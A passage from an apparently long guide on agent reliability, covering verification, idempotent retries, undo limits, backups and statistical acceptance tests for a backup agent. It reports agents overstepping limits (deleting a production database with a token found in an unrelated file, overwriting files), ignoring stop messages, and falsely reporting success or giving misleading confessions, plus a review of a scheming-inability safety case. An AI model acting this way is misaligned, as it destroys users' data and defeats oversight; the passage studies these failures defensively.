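The intended effect should include what must stay the same. An agent that was meant to delete Monday's backup but deleted both would pass a check that only confirmed Monday's file was gone.

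Enforcing such checks seems to help a lot. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents using computer-aided design software falsely claimed success in 22 of 156 attempts without enforced checks, compared with 5 and 4 in two versions that enforced them. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that checking helped most when a command had only partly worked. Checking made no difference for a GPT model that already reported its results cautiously.

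The check also has to cover the whole task. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex controlled robots and claimed success in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed runs, respectively. Telling the agent which grasps and placements had failed only reduced these false claims from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed runs.

A check can also pass only because of when it was run. *Incident-Arena* (2026) used a hidden process that broke a database again about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent made a test write that happened to succeed between two breaks, and reported the database repaired. The backup agent should likewise check the free space again after a few minutes, in case another job is filling the disk.

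### A payment that succeeds but times out

Sometimes the agent can't read the result. Suppose it pays a $400 invoice, and the payment service charges the card but the reply never arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, which it would also see if the request had never reached the service or were still waiting in a queue.

An idempotency key is a unique label that makes it safe to retry a payment. The agent's program attaches the key to the payment request, and the service stores the key with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome and doesn't charge the card again. The table shows how many charges the customer receives.

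| Response to the timeout | Request never arrived | Request still on its way | Charge made, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Look for the charge, retry if it is absent | 1 | 2 | 1, if the list is up to date |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services with these faults. The six strongest usually checked whether an action had taken effect before retrying it, so they duplicated only 0.5% of actions when the reply was lost. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated 56%, because they checked too early and found no sign of the action.

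Li proves that checking for the payment before retrying can't by itself prevent duplicate charges. Suppose that whenever a payment request is lost, the agent retries and gets the invoice paid within ten minutes. If the request is instead an hour late, the agent sees the same things during those ten minutes, so it still retries, and the original request later causes a second charge. Waiting out the delay works if the service guarantees a maximum, but few do. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

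When Li let every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

The program should therefore manage the key, just as it should record version numbers for a guard. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and also mentioned an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always used the valid key.

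*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its details and the current time period. A retry in the next period would get a new key and could charge the customer again, while two genuine payments of the same amount in one period could share a key. It seems safer to create a random key for each intended payment and save it before the first attempt. Services may discard old keys, so the program needs to know how long each service keeps them.

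Some software retries failed requests automatically, without telling the model. In Li's tests, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs without these retries, but in only 50% with them. Builders should turn off automatic retries for requests that have no key and would do harm if repeated.

### Undoing and compensating

If the customer has paid twice, the agent can refund one payment. A refund is a compensating action, which makes up for an effect without erasing it. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, and the customer may have missed another payment in the meantime.

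*POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the saga, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Each step of a long job has a compensating step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. A cancellation can also time out, so it needs its own key and check.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for restoring things exactly:

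- Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email fails the last requirement as soon as someone reads it. Nobody can undo a disclosure, an injury, or a decision that another person made because of a false message. Such actions need a safeguard before they take effect, such as an approval step or a mail tool that holds each message for ten minutes.

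Restoring a backup can erase work added after it was made. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file to undo an agent's edit, they lost a colleague's later additions. Merging the old version with the later changes kept the colleague's work when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The program should therefore check for later changes before it restores anything.

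According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent rolled back to an earlier point can repeat actions it has already taken in the outside world unless a separate log records them. If the program restores the files but keeps the agent's notes, those notes may describe files that no longer exist. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Gemini CLI: moving files to a folder that didn't exist

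In *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, product manager Anuraag Gupta describes asking Google's coding agent Gemini CLI in July 2025 to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. The agent issued a command to create the folder, assumed the command had worked, and started moving files.

The command had failed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves then overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to reverse them failed. If a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file, so each moved file replaces the previous one.

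The command to create the folder did not have its intended effect, and every later command relied on the false assumption that it had. The AI Incident Database reports Gupta's own analysis that the agent never checked the result of that command. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have revealed the problem.

### OpenClaw: an instruction that disappeared

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers and can message from a phone. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked hers to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot.

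The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the program compacted the conversation, replacing older text with a shorter version. She says compaction removed the instruction to wait. The agent began clearing her inbox and kept going while she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over about two minutes. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

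If Yue is right about the cause, comparing the agent's reasons with its commands would not have helped, because deleting the emails was consistent with what remained of its instructions. The requirement to get her approval first was only text in the prompt. If the mail tool had enforced that requirement, it would have survived the compaction.

### PocketOS: a test volume that held real data

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how PocketOS, the company he founded to make software for car-rental companies, lost its database in April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when some credentials didn't match. It decided to delete a storage volume, which held the live database, then found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request to the hosting company, Railway.

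Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The restored database no longer matched the payment system, which was still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the backup. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway later recovered all the data.

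The two accounts differ on some points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted its design didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also thought the deletion had destroyed the recent backups. Railway said the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and that it kept separate disaster backups elsewhere.

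The agent had no authority to delete anything, and it acted without finding out what the volume contained. Looking up which services used the volume should have revealed the mistake. Even without that check, the deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to managing web domains, the only thing Crane wanted it for.

A delay would have helped too. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions made by a program took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

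### Claude Opus 5: a comparison that wiped the database

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 full access to the live database of a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) includes the start of the developer's post, and Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) gives a fuller account based on that post.

While repairing the database's structure, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a structure. The command can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it wipes at the start of every run without asking (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so the command reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared because the old files used to rebuild the structure didn't include them.

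The agent then responded correctly by writing that it had to stop and check for damage and by telling the developer what had happened. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

Press reports say that Claude mistook the live database for a test one. It may instead have known the database was live but not that the command would wipe it. Either way, a program could have caught the error by comparing the shadow address with the live one.

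Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a guard the tool already had, which blocks AI agents from running `prisma migrate reset` without explicit permission. This agent lost the data through a different command, whose name suggests that it only reads. Guarding against the effect is safer than blocking particular commands, for example by giving the agent a database account that can't delete tables.

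### The agent's explanation afterwards

Agents often write dramatic confessions after such incidents. Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this reply as the agent's testimony. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises more caution, because part of the story comes from the chatbot.

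The caution is justified because the confession, like any explanation composed afterwards, is new text, and it answered a question that implied the agent had done wrong. Some of its claims can still be checked against the logs, such as whether anyone requested the deletion and where the token came from. The claim that the agent "guessed" can be checked only if the agent wrote down that assumption beforehand.

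A wrong explanation can also hinder recovery. Gemini told Gupta that it had sent his files to "an unknown location", which would encourage him to search for files it had probably overwritten. In *CRITICAL BUG*, an agent that had wiped a user's drive blamed a mistake in its delete command and claimed to feel "infinite shame, regret, and guilt". An investigator can test the explanation about the command, but the expression of guilt doesn't help find the cause.

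The damage itself is often better evidence. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a database in which every part managed by Prisma was empty, while another part was untouched. A general delete command would have emptied both, so the investigators concluded that a Prisma command was responsible and looked for the settings that had let it reach the live database.

Routine reports deserve similar care. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, but its code failed in a case the tests evidently didn't cover.

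### Stopping an agent while it is running

Yue's messages failed to stop OpenClaw because they were only more text for the agent to process. An agent may not read a new message until it has finished its current work, and even then it may not obey. Crane cites an incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a Cursor agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. According to its later release notes, OpenClaw now lets users correct work in progress on some connections. That should help, but a correction still works only if the model follows it.

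A stop control should cut off the agent's tools, which it could do by revoking the agent's access tokens or closing the gate that every command passes through. It should work from a phone. The builder should test it halfway through a large deletion, since a control that works on an idle agent may fail on a busy one. It should also let an indivisible step finish, so that a database isn't left half changed. A stop control can't recall a payment request that the agent has already sent.

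People may also be too slow to use it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim, in a post since deleted, that Claude Code removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. A program can react faster, for example by pausing the agent after its tenth deletion in a minute. Such a limit wouldn't have saved PocketOS, where a single request deleted everything, so large deletions also need a delay.

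### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

A backup is of little use if the same mistake can destroy it. In *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, the owner of a course platform reports that one command deleted 2.5 years of submissions along with the automatic snapshots. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that its Undo button didn't restore the files.

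Copies in several places don't protect data if one account controls them all. In a 2024 incident that didn't involve an AI agent, Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's data despite keeping copies in more than one region. The fund still had its data because it also kept a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

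The builder should therefore check whether any password or token that the agent has, or could find, can delete the backup. This is a problem for the backup agent, whose job includes deleting backups. She can let it manage one set and send a second set to a separate account that accepts new files but blocks all deletions for thirty days. She should also practise restoring from that account and time it, because users may need the data quickly. On the morning after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the companies had no record of who they were.

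## Deciding whether the link is reliable enough

The builder now has separate measurements of how often the backup agent misreads a check, departs from its own conclusion, acts on stale facts, and falsely reports success. She also has measurements of what the guard lets through. She has to decide from these whether the agent may run unattended.

She shouldn't combine them into one score, because each catches failures the others miss, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) argues. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

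Each measurement therefore needs its own limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the limits before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes rules for turning such results into a decision, though nobody has yet tested whether the rules improve decisions. A simplified version of these rules for the backup agent uses the upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still plausible given the results.

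| What the tests show about an action | Decision |
|---|---|
| The upper bound is within the limit | Deploy |
| No firm rule is broken, but the upper bound is above the limit | Restrict the action to cases where a tested guard prevents the harm |
| The system broke a firm rule, or the failure rate is clearly too high | Reject until someone has fixed the fault and tested again |

A restriction has to prevent the harm, not just make it rarer. If the agent handled only one deletion in twenty, the company would lose fewer backups, but each deletion it handled would be as risky as before.

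### How much error each action can bear

*CASEL* (2026) scales the scrutiny of an action by how likely it is to fail, how much harm it could do and whether anyone can reverse it. The builder can set her limits by the same three factors. The rates below are illustrative.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run an extra integrity check | Nothing to undo | 10% |
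| Pause a job on the approved list | Yes, easily | 1% |
| Move a backup to another disk | Yes, with some work | 0.1% |
| Delete a backup | No | 0.003% |

The last figure depends on how often the company could accept losing its only good backup. If it could accept one loss a century and the agent deletes one file a night, the limit is one in 36,500, or about 0.003%.

She might want to relax this limit because a second set of backups is in a locked account. Srivastava would not allow that, because he classifies actions by the harm they could do without safeguards. The second set counts as a safeguard only once she has shown that she can restore from it.

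The limit can be looser if a person reviews each deletion first. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Small error rates over many steps

If each step has a probability *p* of a mismatch and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mismatch in *n* steps is

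1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent's actions depart from its reasoning in 0.3% of steps, the chance of at least one mismatch in 200 steps is 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%. At 1.8%, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite playing poker, the chance is about 97%. To keep it below 5%, the builder would need a rate below about one in 3,900 steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how long a task an agent can finish half the time. If any single error ruins the task, the formula gives about 230 steps at an error rate of 0.3% per step and 38 at 1.8%. Many errors, such as reading the same log twice, do no such harm. To estimate the risk to the backups, the builder should therefore count only the commands that can do damage, and the backup agent may issue just one of those a night.

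### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The tester can't conclude that the rate is zero, because an agent with a failure rate of 0.3% would pass the same test 41% of the time.

This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. Meeting the deletion limit would take about 109,000 clean trials, or 300 years of nightly runs. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

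The builder can reach the target faster by testing the agent and the guard separately, since the chance of a loss is the chance of a wrong attempt times the chance that the guard misses it. If 299 clean trials put the chance of a wrong attempt below 1%, the guard's miss rate has to be below about 0.27%. To show that, she has to force about 1,100 wrong deletions and see the guard block every one. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. But the forced deletions have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or the bound on the guard's miss rate is of little use.

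Adding another safeguard may help less than it seems to. If two safeguards fail independently, one 10% of the time and the other 20%, both fail 2% of the time. Srivastava points out that without evidence of independence, the figure could be anything from 0% to 10%.

Difficult tests can also be more informative than ordinary ones. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe system fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time, one pass is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials of a test that the unsafe system fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. Such a test helps distinguish good agents from bad ones, but it doesn't measure how often an agent fails on ordinary nights.

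### Failures come in clusters

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but agents' failures often aren't. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting model but not an established law. In one simulated vending business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some runs and rarely recovered.

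One early mistake can cause many later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its original error. That error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem.

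Clustering changes the 200-step calculation. At an average mismatch rate of 0.3% per step, a run has 0.6 mismatches on average. If mismatches always came in groups of 20, only 3% of runs would contain any, instead of the 45% the formula gives. That would be better for a builder who needs runs with no mismatches, but worse for one who relies on recovering from occasional errors, because a recovery procedure that can handle one wrong command may not handle 20.

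Dependence between trials nearly always weakens the result of the clean test. Suppose the 300 trials were 30 nights, each run ten times. A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to estimate how many independent trials they are worth. Here *m* is the number of runs per case, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between cases. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77 on a set of general-assistant tasks.

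| 300 clean trials | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different nights | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 nights, ten runs each, ρ = 0.30 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 30 nights, ten runs each, ρ = 0.77 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 30 nights, all ten runs always agree | 30 | 9.5% |

The builder can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count only the distinct nights. Even those may be too similar, for example if Thursday's copy was intact on all of them.

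Repeated runs of the same case can show whether the agent behaves consistently, but they can't replace new cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks made the uncertainty about the average look 2.9 times smaller than it was.

### Missed failures against benign blocks

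A stricter guard misses fewer unsafe deletions but also blocks more safe ones. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 1,000 deletions, 10 of which are unsafe, and each safe deletion blocked costs $20 of the administrator's time. The loose guard misses 10% of unsafe deletions and blocks 1% of safe ones, while the strict guard misses 1% and blocks 20%.

| | Loose guard | Strict guard |
|---|---|---|
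| Expected missed failures | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected benign blocks | 9.9 | 198 |
| Cost of benign blocks | $198 | $3,960 |
| Total cost if a missed failure costs $50,000 | $50,198 | $8,960 |
| Total cost if a missed failure costs $500 | $698 | $4,010 |

The strict guard is cheaper when a missed failure costs more than about $4,200. If only one deletion in 1,000 were unsafe, that threshold would rise to about $42,000, so the choice also depends on a failure rate the builder may know only roughly.

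The $20 figure is probably too low for a guard that blocks often, because an administrator who has dismissed 190 false alarms may approve the next blocked action without reading it. Average costs are also little help in judging whether the company could survive the worst case, which Srivastava requires the record to cover separately.

Wang and colleagues tested two guards on their industrial system, each over 72 simulated tasks. The stricter guard stopped all 64 unsafe attempts, while the weaker one let 16 hazardous changes through. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the rules the stricter guard enforced also defined what counted as unsafe. The agent completed about as many tasks with the stricter guard (54) as with the weaker one (52), but 18 tasks were handed to a person under the stricter guard and only 4 under the weaker one. The stricter guard was worth using if avoiding 16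 hazardous changes justifies 14 extra handovers.

### What a test result covers

A test result applies to the agent as tested, with the same model, prompt, tools and task length. Even small differences in these can matter. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that many handled tool failures well but were still sensitive to how their instructions were worded.

Results from short tasks may not hold for long ones, even for the same early steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open models, each comparing a task with a version that had twice as many steps. Accuracy on the steps they shared was lower in the longer version each time, largely because its prompt also contained longer lists.

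This is one reason not to extrapolate from curves of success against task length. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that such curves can't establish that the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the risk within each task is constant.

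Some changes therefore require new tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The agent's reasoning, conclusions and commands |
| New instructions or deletion rule | The same, with cases that the new wording affects |
| New tool or wider permissions | What a wrong command could now reach, and whether the guard covers it |
| Longer runs, or a new way of shortening the record | Runs of the new length |
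| Change to the storage system | The guard's conditions and a full restore |
| Change to the guard | The guard, using forced failures |
| Wrong deletion or near miss | That night and others like it |

In Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence lists what it depends on, so a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. If the guard is ordinary code, its tests remain valid when the model changes, although the new model may make mistakes the tests don't cover. The scheme doesn't account for many small changes adding up, so the approval also needs an expiry date.

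### What an assessor should demand

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment" (quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that traditional safety cases assume a stable design and known ways of failing, and that agents have neither.

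*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity, but found that it didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory.

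They also disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012, one faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Anyone assessing the backup agent should likewise ask what a single approved command could destroy.

The assessor should ask for:

- the exact claim, the system it covers and the date it expires
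- the failure limits, with proof that someone set them before the test
- the number of different cases and of repeats, with every failure listed
- separate results for misread facts, wrong conclusions, mismatches, stale facts and false reports
- the result of swapping the agent's reasoning, if anyone will rely on it to explain or control the agent
- the guard's missed failures and benign blocks
- the strongest known objections, including those nobody has answered
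- enough raw records to score a sample again

A test can be faulty because its checker alters the state it is grading. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), this raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3% and changed which agents ranked highest. Scoring a sample of runs twice and comparing the state before and after would expose this kind of fault.

### An acceptance record for the backup agent

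The record can be short if it points to the full evidence. The results in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its guard, the agent deletes the only good backup on fewer than one night in 36,500. Its command matches its recorded conclusion on at least 99% of nights. |
| Evidence | On 299 different nights when Monday's file had to stay, the agent never tried to delete it, and every command matched the conclusion. The guard stopped all 1,100 forced wrong deletions. It blocked 12 of 300 safe ones. A full restore from the locked account took three hours. |
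| Residual risk | The deletion bound has 90% confidence and applies only to nights and mistakes like those tested. The remaining copy could fail just after a deletion. The guard may lack a condition that nobody thought of. |
| Fallback action | Keep every file, pause the approved jobs and call the administrator, then a second person after ten minutes. |
| Person responsible | The head of operations, by name, who neither built nor tested the agent. |
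| Decision | Restrict to one deletion a night, always through the guard. Expires after six months or when a listed change requires a new test. |

A complete record doesn't prove that the person who signs it understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can now write documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the case, make predictions from it and challenge it, and having them list what they don't understand. Before signing, the head of operations could predict what will happen if Thursday's drive fails at 2:05 and the administrator's phone is off. The builder could then test that prediction on a copy of the storage.
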